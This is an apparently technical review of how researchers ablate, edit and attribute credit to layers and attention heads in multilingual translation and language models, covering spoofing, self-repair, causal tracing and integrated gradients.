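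### Which parts can take over

Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, took a less drastic approach and left parts of the model at their random starting values while the rest trained. The models translated from Turkish to English:

| Parts left random | BLEU, 213 million parameters | BLEU, 63 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 23.9 |
| Feed-forward layers | 23.2 | 22.7 |
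| Attention | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Both | 4.4 | 3.9 |

A translation model keeps most of its quality when either its attention or its feed-forward layers are left random, but not when only the word vectors are trained. The loss also depends on the size of the layers. After Bogoychev cut the feed-forward layers of the larger model to a quarter of their width, leaving them random lowered the score by 0.2 points, while leaving attention random lowered it by 3.1. With much smaller attention matrices, the losses were 3.0 points for random feed-forward layers and 1.3 for random attention.

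Bogoychev concludes that attention and feed-forward layers "fulfil the same functionality". A safer conclusion is that either can learn most of what the other normally does. A random layer also differs from a missing one because it still supplies thousands of arbitrary combinations of its inputs, which the trained parts can learn to use.

### Removing parts from a trained model

Results look very different when researchers remove a part that the model has learned to use. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, replaced the output of one sub-layer at a time with zeros and measured the drop in BLEU. The decoder's feed-forward layers turned out to be the most important parts of the model, and its self-attention layers the least important. Yang and colleagues published their opposite result in the same year, with Tu as a co-author of both papers, and on the same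 English–German task with the same size of model:

| Part of the decoder | Removed from one layer after training | Left out of all six layers in training |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Most damaging | 0.16 BLEU lost |
| Self-attention | Least damaging | 4.69 BLEU lost |

The second row makes sense because a model that loses one self-attention layer can still use the other five to attend to the words it has already written, but it can't do this once all six are gone. Wang and Tu found a similar pattern when they removed unimportant parts cumulatively. Removing the first three or four made no difference, but removing more did serious harm.

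The first row can't be a matter of quantity, because removing a single feed-forward layer did more harm than leaving out all six. In a trained model, the later layers expect the correction that the feed-forward layer normally adds. A model that never had the layer has learned to produce a suitable vector without it. Removal at test time therefore measures how far this set of weights relies on the part, and training without it measures how far the task requires such a part. (Wang and Tu capped each drop at 10 percent of the full model's score, so their ranking doesn't distinguish a loss of 3 points from one of 20.)

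The two kinds of test sometimes agree. Wang and Tu also trained models from scratch without seven decoder parts that had seemed unimportant when removed from a trained model. English to German scored 27.60 BLEU, against 27.56 for the full model, and English to French lost 0.35 points. The parts that a trained model can spare are thus a reasonable guess at what a new model can do without. But a new model can sometimes also do without parts that a trained model needs, as the decoder's feed-forward layers show.

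In another test, they moved each layer's weights back towards their random starting values and recorded how far the weights could move before BLEU fell by half a point. This gave mostly the same ranking, except for the feed-forward layers at the bottom of the decoder. The model translated badly without these layers, but lost little quality when their weights were moved a long way back. It seems to have depended more on getting some output from them than on exactly what they had learned.

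Removing many of the feed-forward layers from a multilingual model at test time can do almost no harm. The largest version of NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion parameters, 51.6 billion of them in its 1,536 feed-forward experts. In *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022) removed three quarters of these experts without retraining, choosing which to remove separately for each language pair. The pruned model averaged 35.09 chrF++ over 30 languages, compared with 35.07 for the complete model.

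In a variant that scored 35.03, the gate had ranked the remaining experts in each layer first for about 69 percent of tokens, so it had ranked the removed experts first for up to 31 percent. The remaining experts evidently replaced them well enough. But the experts as a whole add little, since a 3.3-billion-parameter version with ordinary feed-forward layers in their place scored 34.06. Koishekenov and colleagues kept different experts for different language pairs, so an expert that can be removed for one pair may still matter for another.

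Moslem, Wassie and Abebe (2026), in *AfriNLLB*, removed whole decoder layers, including their attention, from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. They first fine-tuned it on 15 language pairs, most of them with an African language. They then tried the model without each of its 12 decoder layers in turn, deleted the one whose absence hurt chrF++ least, and repeated the procedure on what was left. Removing the first or last layer did substantial damage, while some others were hardly missed. (Wang and Tu had also found that the parts nearest the input and output mattered most.) Finally, Moslem and colleagues fine-tuned the shortened models again, which they describe as crucial in every case. Average chrF++ was as follows:

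| Model | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| Original NLLB-200, before any fine-tuning | 56.22 | 47.89 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers kept | 57.61 | 49.97 |
| 4 decoder layers removed, fine-tuned again | 56.98 | 50.05 |
| 6 decoder layers removed, fine-tuned again | 56.48 | 49.34 |
| 8 decoder layers removed, fine-tuned again | 55.62 | 47.80 |
| 4 decoder and 4 encoder layers removed, fine-tuned again | 54.32 | 49.64 |

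Moslem and colleagues report that removing half the decoder gives similar or better quality than the original model, which was not fine-tuned. Compared with the fine-tuned model with all its layers, removing six layers lowers the score by 1.1 points for translation into English and 0.6 points for translation from English. COMET, which was not used to choose the layers, fell from 70.91 to 68.98 for translation from English with six layers removed, and to 65.68 with eight removed.

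In the last row, which is the most informative about languages, removing four encoder layers as well lowered scores by 2.7 points for translation into English but only 0.4 points for translation out of it. For French, the loss was 3.2 points into French and zero out of it. When the source is English or French, the encoder processes a language with plentiful training data, while in the opposite directions it mostly processes African languages. The procedure for choosing layers mainly scored translations into African languages, so it could remove encoder layers that mattered for processing text in those languages without detecting the loss. A layer that looks dispensable in one direction can therefore be important in the other, even though every language uses the same weights.

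### Do attention heads serve all languages?

If attention can take over from feed-forward layers, content common to several languages might be in the attention layers too. Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compare tokens in parallel, each with its own weights. Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, removed heads from a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. At each step, they translated a set of sentences with each remaining head removed in turn, then deleted the head whose removal lowered BLEU least. Removing all 96 self-attention heads in the encoder this way takes 4,656 rounds of translation per language.

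About 30 percent of the heads in both the encoder's self-attention and the cross-attention could be removed with little loss and no retraining. The most important heads were largely the same for all five languages, with a few exceptions. Removing one cross-attention head raised the Korean score by 0.03 BLEU but lowered others by up to 0.5, and one encoder head was very important for Korean but not for Spanish. Korean is the only non-European language of the five, so it is roughly where one would expect a difference.

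The design favours agreement in one respect, because every translation is in English. Chiang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Down Multilingual Machine Translation*, trained models on 60 languages, including some that write all of them. They put a multiplier of 1 on each head and calculated how strongly the training loss would react to a small change in it, a measure of importance that involves no removal. They then ranked the heads for each language pair and correlated the rankings of different pairs. In the model that translates both into and out of English, the average correlations were:

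| Direction | Encoder heads | Decoder heads |
|---|---|---|
| Into English | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Out of English | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Different language pairs in Kim and colleagues' setting therefore rely on similar decoder heads partly because the output language is always the same. When the output language varies, the pairs rely on somewhat different decoder heads, although the correlation of 0.76 is still strong. The pairs also differ more in which encoder heads they rely on when translating out of English, even though the source language is always the same. Chiang and colleagues suggest that some encoder weights prepare the sentence for a particular target language, which was possible in their models because the encoder input included the target tag.

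Both studies rank heads by importance, which doesn't show what the heads do. A head could be equally important for Spanish and Korean but pick out different things in each.

### What this means for shared content

A decoder can learn to write ten languages without feed-forward layers, so attention and the encoder must be able to carry the content that languages share. Some of the most important attention heads do serve many language pairs. But a model trained with feed-forward layers may still store shared content in them, and Wang and Tu's results suggest that such models come to rely heavily on these layers.

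Qu and Watanabe's Triangle model is of this kind, and it still had all its shared feed-forward layers when it reverted to its supervised directions. One could train the same model without the shared feed-forward layers in the decoder and then switch off the language-specific ones. If the new model still translated Italian sentences tagged for German into good Dutch, that behaviour would not require the shared layers. The original model may have used them for it anyway, and testing that would require intervening in the original model.

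## Does the damage from removing a layer show what the layer stored?

If a model can no longer write German after researchers switch off one of its layers, the conclusion that the layer stored the model's German rests on several assumptions. The damage must come from losing the layer's information, not from the disturbance that removal causes. Other layers must not have hidden part of the damage. The layer must also have held the ability itself, rather than only switched on something held elsewhere. Most experiments on these assumptions use language models, which continue a text token by token, much as a translation decoder does, but have no separate encoder.

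### What to put in the layer's place

The later layers of a trained network need some input in place of the removed part's output. Researchers can use zeros, the part's average output over many texts (mean replacement) or its output on another, randomly chosen text (resampling). All three delete what the part computed about the current sentence. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that a replacement can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then process the sentence as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

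To measure spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. Any constant deletes all information about the current sentence, so if zeros do more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. They tested this on the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone. The model should name John as the recipient. For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeros, 33.0 percent as much as the mean and 17.7 percent as much as resampling. Almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a part therefore typically came from spoofing, not from the loss of information.

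The choice of replacement also changes which parts look important. As a more careful comparison, Li and Janson replaced each part's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The ranking from zero replacement had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from this method, compared with 0.825 for mean replacement and 0.907 for the best constant. Wang and Tu ranked translation components using zeros, so their ranking might look different with another replacement. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, with zeros, a pruned model had to keep more of its components to perform well.

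Zero sounds neutral, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain why it often isn't. Suppose that a neuron has the value 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. The uninformative value is 4. Zero lies far beyond the value for "false", so zeroing the neuron pushes the model towards "false" whatever the statement. They measure this push as a dose,

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

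where v is the replacement, m is the midpoint of the two values, and Δ is the value for the opposite statement minus the value for the current one. A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the distinction, and −1 swaps true for false. In the example, zeroing the neuron on a true statement gives 2(4 − 0)/(3 − 5) = −4, four times as far from the midpoint as a full swap. Mean replacement gives a dose near 0 on average, but not for every pair of statements.

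When Qu and Watanabe switched off the language-specific layers, they in effect replaced the layers' output with zeros. On Triangle, all three languages have such a layer, so the model had never run without one in training. The later decoder layers received unfamiliar input, but the output was still good Dutch, so the disturbance can't have been severe. On IWSLT17, English has no layer of its own, so the model already uses zeros when it translates into English. Switching off the Romanian layer there could therefore act as an instruction to produce English. If English came out, it would not show that the rest of the network defaults to English when it gets no instruction.

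### When other parts make up for the loss

The damage from removing a layer can also understate what the layer contributed, because later layers can make up for part of the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, and tracked how much each later layer added to the score of the most likely next token. A later attention layer often added more than before, and some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the score lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score at the middle layers, where the effects were strongest.

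This is called self-repair, or the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused the effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a model compensate for removing a single attention head on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up 0.3. This self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30 percent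 of it came from the final normalisation step. Removing a head tends to shorten the running vector, and normalisation then scales up what remains, including the other parts' contributions to the correct token's score.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that later layers can appear to "repair" damage without doing anything new. For example, suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a second always subtracts 40 percent of whatever the first adds, for a total of 3. Without the first neuron, the second has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, as if something had repaired a loss of 2.

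To test this, they varied the signal in one or two key neurons of four language models that judged whether statements were true. A backup that is triggered only by a fault should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, then switch on. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later components they examined changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. The evidence is good for that task, and seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small behaved the same way on the Mary and John sentences. Whether this explanation accounts for self-repair in general is still open.

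None of these experiments used a translation model, but a trained translation decoder has the same kinds of layers and could compensate in the same way. The small losses in Qu and Watanabe's supervised directions may therefore understate what the language-specific layers normally contribute. Spoofing increases the measured damage and self-repair reduces it, so a part's actual contribution could be larger or smaller than the damage suggests.

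### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A part is necessary for an ability if the ability disappears without it, and sufficient if the ability survives when researchers remove everything else. Neither property means that the part stores the ability. The last linear map in a decoder is necessary for writing German, but it is equally necessary for every other language. A part that only selects German, or passes on information from an earlier layer, is also necessary.

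*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) draws a similar distinction for facts in language models, between components that supply a fact and components that turn it into the required form of answer. If only the second kind is edited, the fact can still come out when the question takes another form, and further training can bring back the original answer. Edits to the components that supply the fact were more robust. This suggests a general test for storage: look for the same content in another form. Rescoring the Triangle output as Dutch tested for the meaning of the sentence in this way. A Dutch translation gives no evidence about German vocabulary or grammar, which the German layer may still have held.

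A component can also be necessary for many different tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the components behind six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each example, they selected the 10% of attention heads and feed-forward layers with the highest attribution scores. A task's "circuit" consisted of the components selected in at least half of 1,000 examples. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and composition, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. The average difference in accuracy between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method and 5.4 with another.

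The circuits overlapped heavily and contained largely the same feed-forward layers. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, although the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4 percent of those selected for a typical example. Li and Subramani used zeros as replacement values, but using means led to the same conclusions. If feed-forward layers in translation models are equally general, removing a whole layer could ruin a translation without showing that the layer stored the sentence's meaning.

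Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they infer a brain region's function from the effects of an injury. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region harms only task 1 and damage to another harms only task 2. Both results are needed. If removing one layer lowers Korean by 10 BLEU and Spanish by 1, Korean may simply be more sensitive to any damage. If removing a second layer lowers Spanish by 10 and Korean by 1, a difference in sensitivity can't explain both results.

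*Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021) comes close to showing a double dissociation in a translation model whose training assigns some neurons to all languages and others to particular language pairs. Erasing a random 20 percent of the general neurons lowered every pair's score by about 15 to 20 BLEU. Erasing half of the neurons assigned to one pair greatly reduced that pair's score but lowered the others only slightly. Comparing pairs gives the crossed pattern that a double dissociation requires, because erasing each pair's neurons mainly harms that pair. But the training method was designed to create this division, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model divides its neurons this way.

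The Triangle ablation provides only half of a double dissociation between meaning and language choice. A full double dissociation would show that the two abilities depend on different parts of the model, but not what those parts store. The same pattern would appear if one part selected the language and another selected content stored in a third part.

### A common core and language-specific weights

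The most ambitious attempt to separate shared and language-specific parts by removal comes from neuroscience. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, used six language models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters each. They fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French books and gave every weight θ an importance score for each language L:

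I_L(θ) = |θ| · Σₜ |∂Loss_L / ∂θ at training step t|

A weight scores highly if it is large and small changes to it strongly affect the model's error. The core consists of the 1 percent of weights with the highest total score across English, Chinese and French. For the English-specific set, the researchers took each weight's percentile rank for English, subtracted the higher of its ranks for Chinese and French, and chose the 1 percent of weights with the largest results. They then set one group at a time to zero, taking the same share of weights from every layer and component.

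Removing the core raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on English text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a model that had lost all its knowledge and gave each token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 150,000. Lost information can't explain a perplexity so far above that, but spoofing can, because later layers that receive abnormal input may assign high probabilities to the wrong words.

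Cui and colleagues, who were mainly interested in the brain, used scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* for about 100 minutes in their native English, Chinese or French. They predicted the activity at each point of the cortex from a model's final-layer vectors for the text, then correlated the prediction with the scan. Removing the core lowered this correlation by 60.32 percent on average. Removing language-specific weights had smaller effects, which were strongest for native speakers of the matching language. However, removing either the English or the French weights affected the predictions for both English and French speakers, so the separation was not clean.

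The language-specific results thus approximate a double dissociation between languages, although they concern predictions of brain activity, not what the models can write. No such dissociation is available for the core, because removing it damages everything. The core may contain knowledge that all three languages share, or just weights that every computation needs. Cui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest removing different percentages of the weights, and comparing models whose general language ability has suffered equally. They included a control with randomly chosen weights, but their score favours large weights, so removing an equal number of random ones is probably a milder intervention.

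The selection rules also affect the result. A weight with scores of 30, 0 and 0 has a higher total than one with 9, 9 and 9, so the "core" can include weights that matter for only one language. The rule for language-specific weights compares ranks, so it favors a weight at the 60th percentile for English and the 10th for the other languages (a difference of 50) over one at the 99th and the 60th (39). The language-specific sets may therefore contain many weights of middling importance, which would partly explain why removing them does less harm.

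### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers can also edit part of a model instead of removing it. If a layer stores a fact, it should be the best place to change that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues located each fact by causal tracing. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The next step is to copy the feed-forward outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the noise-free run into the noisy one. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those outputs carry. To edit a fact, Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, which makes a small change to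 the second feed-forward matrix of one layer so that the prompt leads to a new answer.

Tracing did not predict where edits would work. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME's average scores were above 96 percent in every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But even with other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent.

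Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit would show only that changing that layer can change the output.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthful answers. They chose the 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers, then trained the most effective edit they could find at those heads. The edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the model for truthfulness with no restriction on which heads could change. Equally optimised edits at 16 random heads often worked as well too. When they edited one head at a time, 5 of the 24 heads they tried were just as effective, and none of those 5 was good at distinguishing true from false answers.

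In other models, the traced location sometimes predicts where editing works, but this needs to be checked for each model. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing results and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of one model but only 0.33 in another, although three localisation methods agreed with one another in both. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better edits at the layers with stronger traces. Tracing is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the phrasing.

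Adding a language-specific layer is also an edit to the model. It shows that a layer in the middle of the decoder can control the output language, but an ordinary multilingual model, which has no such layer, may determine the language elsewhere.

### Tests that would separate storing from selecting

Qu and Watanabe do not report results for mean replacement, swapping layers, a random control, or removing the shared layer. All four tests would be possible with their trained models.

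The first test replaces a language's layer with its average output. Write the term that the German layer adds as an average plus a part that varies from token to token:

t · LSL(h) = m + d(h)

Switching the layer off removes both m and d(h), while mean replacement removes only d(h). The constant m can favour German words in general, but it can't contain a different German word for each context. If the translations stayed in German and were as good as before with mean replacement, the layer would be mainly a selector. If they stayed in German but their grammar or choice of words got worse, the layer probably also stored some German. A return to Dutch would be harder to interpret, because selecting German may itself need a signal that varies, such as one that is stronger at the first word. Both Li and Janson and Li and Subramani have used mean replacement, but in language models.

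Another experiment is to request German with the tag but run the Dutch layer. This shows whether the output language follows the tag or the layer when they conflict. It doesn't test storage, because Dutch output would be expected whether the Dutch layer only selects Dutch or also stores it. It would be more informative to combine the average m from the German layer with the varying part d(h) from the Dutch layer. Good German from this hybrid would mean that the varying part contains little that is specific to either language.

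*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) reports the closest experiment so far. It takes versions of the language model Qwen3-8B, each specialised for reasoning in one language, and replaces middle layers in the French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili versions with layers from the English one. The models still reasoned in their own language almost 100 percent of the time, and their results improved. For French, the swap closed 89 percent of the gap to a model that reasons through English, but for Chinese only 27 percent. The English layers evidently improved the reasoning without making the models switch to English, so the parts that determine the language must lie at least partly outside those layers.

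A random control would switch off randomly chosen parameters elsewhere in the decoder, as many as the German layer contains and preferably with a similar total effect on the running vector. Li and Subramani ran controls of this kind in language models, as did Cui and colleagues. On Triangle, general damage is already an unlikely explanation, since it would hardly make the model produce good Dutch when asked for German. The control matters more for the small losses in the supervised directions, which almost any disturbance of the decoder could cause.

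The last test is to remove the shared feed-forward layer as well, which could supply the missing half of the double dissociation. If that layer holds the meaning and the German layer selects the language, an Italian sentence tagged for German should give the following results:

| Shared layer | German layer | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Good German |
| On | Off | Good Dutch (observed) |
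| Off | On | German with the wrong meaning |
| Off | Off | Dutch with the wrong meaning |

If the model produced good German in the third condition instead, the meaning would have to be available elsewhere, possibly in the shared layers above and below, so one would have to remove those too. If it produced gibberish, the removal might only have disrupted the decoder, and the next step would be to try mean replacement.

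Wang and Tu removed shared feed-forward layers one at a time, but their models each translate a single language pair and so have no other output language to switch to. Pires and colleagues concluded from their work on language-specific encoder layers that shared layers are crucial for transferring knowledge between languages, but their conclusion is about training. The closest experiment in a multilingual translation model is the erasure of general neurons in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*. Running a language identification program on the resulting translations would show whether they were still in the right language.

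## How does integrated gradients divide credit among layers?

Besides ablation, Qu and Watanabe used attribution to compare their shared and language-specific layers, dividing the credit for an output word among the layers. They used integrated gradients, a method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to score inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence.

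### When the gradient is flat

The gradient of a model's output lists how fast the output changes when each input number changes slightly. In a linear model, the rate for an input times its value is exactly what the input adds to the output, so this product is a natural first attempt at attribution for a neural network. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

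f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. A translation model is often in the same position. A probability can't exceed 1, so once the model gives "Hola" a probability of 0.999, small changes to any vector hardly matter, however much the choice depended on that vector.

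Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients all the way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. The score of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where F is the output and α moves the input in a straight line from x′ (α = 0) to x (α = 1). The integral is the average gradient along the line. In the example, with a reference input of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average of ½ times the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the whole rise.

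In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points. With five points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two gradients are 1 and three are 0, so the score is 0.8. With 125 points it is 0.992. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5 percent, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was so non-linear. That model was an older Google system built from recurrent layers, not a Transformer. They applied the method to its German translation of "good morning ladies and gentlemen", using a reference input in which the vectors of all source tokens except the start and end markers were zero. Most of the credit for "und" went to "and".

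### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a model that behaves strangely. They therefore chose their method by its formal properties, or axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and the reference input differ in one number and give different outputs, that number gets a non-zero score |
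| Dummy | A number that the output doesn't depend on gets a score of zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores |
| Linearity | If a network is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores |
| Completeness | The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′) |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values, and equal reference values, get equal scores |

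The plain gradient fails the first requirement. Completeness is the most useful in practice because it lets us check the approximation. In the five-point example, the scores add up to 0.8 but the output rose by 1, so five points are too few.

Integrated gradients is not the only method that satisfies these axioms. Integrating along any other single path from x′ to x that only moves towards x satisfies all of them except symmetry, and averaging over several paths can satisfy symmetry as well. The Shapley–Shubik method, from economics, switches the inputs from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. Suppose that the output is the smaller of two numbers, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole straight line, while Shapley–Shubik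 gives each number ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". If producing a German word requires both the right meaning and a signal to write German, the two methods could divide the credit between them quite differently.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) disproves the claim, as Sundararajan and colleagues stated it, that path methods are the only ones that satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and implementation invariance. They had taken the theorem from work on sharing the costs of a project, where extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. These restrictions don't apply to neural networks, so a method whose path doubles back also satisfies the four axioms. The claim does hold, for smooth networks and many others, with a further axiom that no score may be negative if moving any input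 towards its actual value never lowers the output.

### From inputs to hidden units

An input affects the output through hidden units, so one can also ask how much of its credit passes through each unit. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) call this quantity conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* The conductance of a unit y is the credit that flows through it from all inputs:

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

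Computing this directly was so slow that they limited one of their experiments to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to reduce it to

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

At each step along the line, integrated gradients multiplies the gradient for y by the change in y, then adds up the products. The model's input moves in a straight line, but the values the network computes for y may follow a curve or double back, so the repaired axiom's guarantee against negative scores may not hold for hidden units.

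Suppose a hidden unit computes y = 2x and the output is the smaller of y and 1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print "max", but their numbers fit "min".) As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises with y until x reaches 0.5, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 1 is zero, but y has a conductance of 1. An earlier measure, internal influence, averages the gradient for y without multiplying by the change in y, which can give the wrong sign. If y = −x and the output equals y, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1. The conductance of y is then −1, but its internal influence is +1.

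Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation in an image classifier. They selected the ten highest-scoring filters (groups of units that look for the same pattern) for each image and removed them one at a time. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the resulting drop in the predicted label's score, compared with 0.49 for internal influence. The gradient times the unit's value had the highest correlation, at 0.92, but Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the test favours this method because removing one filter is much like taking a large gradient step. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484 filters in total, changed the predicted label.

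The agreement has limits when researchers remove several units at once. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the change in output only when every unit in the layer is reset to its reference value. Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of the units in one layer of a digit classifier and compared the change in output with the sum of those units' scores. Conductance had an average error of 255.5, no better than the 255.3 for a single gradient times each unit's change. DeepLIFT, a related method that uses differences instead of gradients, had an average error of 145.7.

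### Applying the method directly to a layer

One can also apply integrated gradients directly to a layer by treating the layer's output as the model's input and moving that output in a straight line. Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods that Qu and Watanabe used, offers both this direct version and conductance. For the direct version, Captum runs the model on the reference input and on the actual input, and records the layer's output each time. It then moves the layer's output from the first value to the second while everything else in the model keeps processing the actual input. For conductance, it moves the model's input instead, so every layer changes at once.

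In a network where all information passes through the layer, both versions give scores that add up to the same total. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* writes this condition as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes the layer's output and G computes the rest of the network. A Transformer's feed-forward layer doesn't meet this condition, because the residual connection carries the running vector past the layer and later decoder layers also receive the encoder's vectors through cross-attention. Fully accounting for the change in output at SD's middle decoder layer would require scores for the shared layer, the language-specific layer, the running vector that bypasses both, and the encoder's vectors, at every token position. The scores of the two feed-forward layers alone need not add up to that change.

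The two versions also measure different things when there is a bypass. The direct version changes only the layer, so by completeness its scores add up to

F(x) − F(x with the layer's output replaced by its reference output)

This is the effect of an ablation. Applied to a single layer, the direct version therefore adds nothing to ablation except a division of the effect among the layer's neurons. The main layer methods in Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* differ as follows:

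| Method | What moves | What a layer's total score means |
|---|---|---|
| Layer conductance | The model's input, and everything after it | Credit that flows through the layer |
| Layer integrated gradients, one layer | Only that layer's output | Effect of replacing the layer's output |
| Layer integrated gradients, several layers | The outputs of those layers together | Each layer's share of the effect of replacing them all |
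| Internal influence | The model's input, and everything after it | Sensitivity to the layer, without regard to how far its output moved |
| Layer feature ablation | Nothing gradually; values are replaced outright | Effect of each replacement |

The third method requires that none of the layers feeds into another. It therefore applies to the shared and language-specific feed-forward layers within one decoder layer, which run in parallel, but not to feed-forward layers in different decoder layers.

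Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation lists a reference input of zero and 50 points as the defaults. That is fewer points than Sundararajan and colleagues used for translation, but Captum spaces and weights its points by a more efficient rule. If the direct version receives token numbers instead of vectors, zero means whichever token has the number 0, not an absence of input. Captum's completeness check compares the scores with F(x) − F(x′), so for a single Transformer feed-forward layer it can report an error even when the integral is exact.

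Qu and Watanabe don't name the Captum method they used. They cite Dhamdhere and colleagues for layer attribution, which suggests conductance. But they describe the scores as contributions computed "by integrated gradients", which fits either version. Their paper also omits the reference input and the number of points, so only their released code, AdapNonCenter, could show all three details. They plot separate scores for the two linear maps inside each feed-forward layer. These maps run one after the other, so the same credit can pass through both, and adding their scores would count it twice.

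Whichever version they used, attribution has an advantage over the learned weight t as a measure of how much a language depends on its own layer. Halving t and doubling the layer's output leaves the score unchanged, because the gradient with respect to that output halves while the distance the output moves during integration doubles.

### One output word at a time

Integrated gradients needs a single number to divide, but a translation model produces a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position. Researchers therefore choose one position and one word, and hold the earlier output words fixed:

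F = P(word k | source sentence, words 1 to k − 1)

In Captum, a target index selects the position and word, and the earlier words can be passed as extra arguments, which stay fixed along the whole line. To score a full sentence, one repeats the procedure for each word. If F is the log probability, the results can be added, because a sentence's log probability is the sum of its words' log probabilities and integrated gradients is linear in F.

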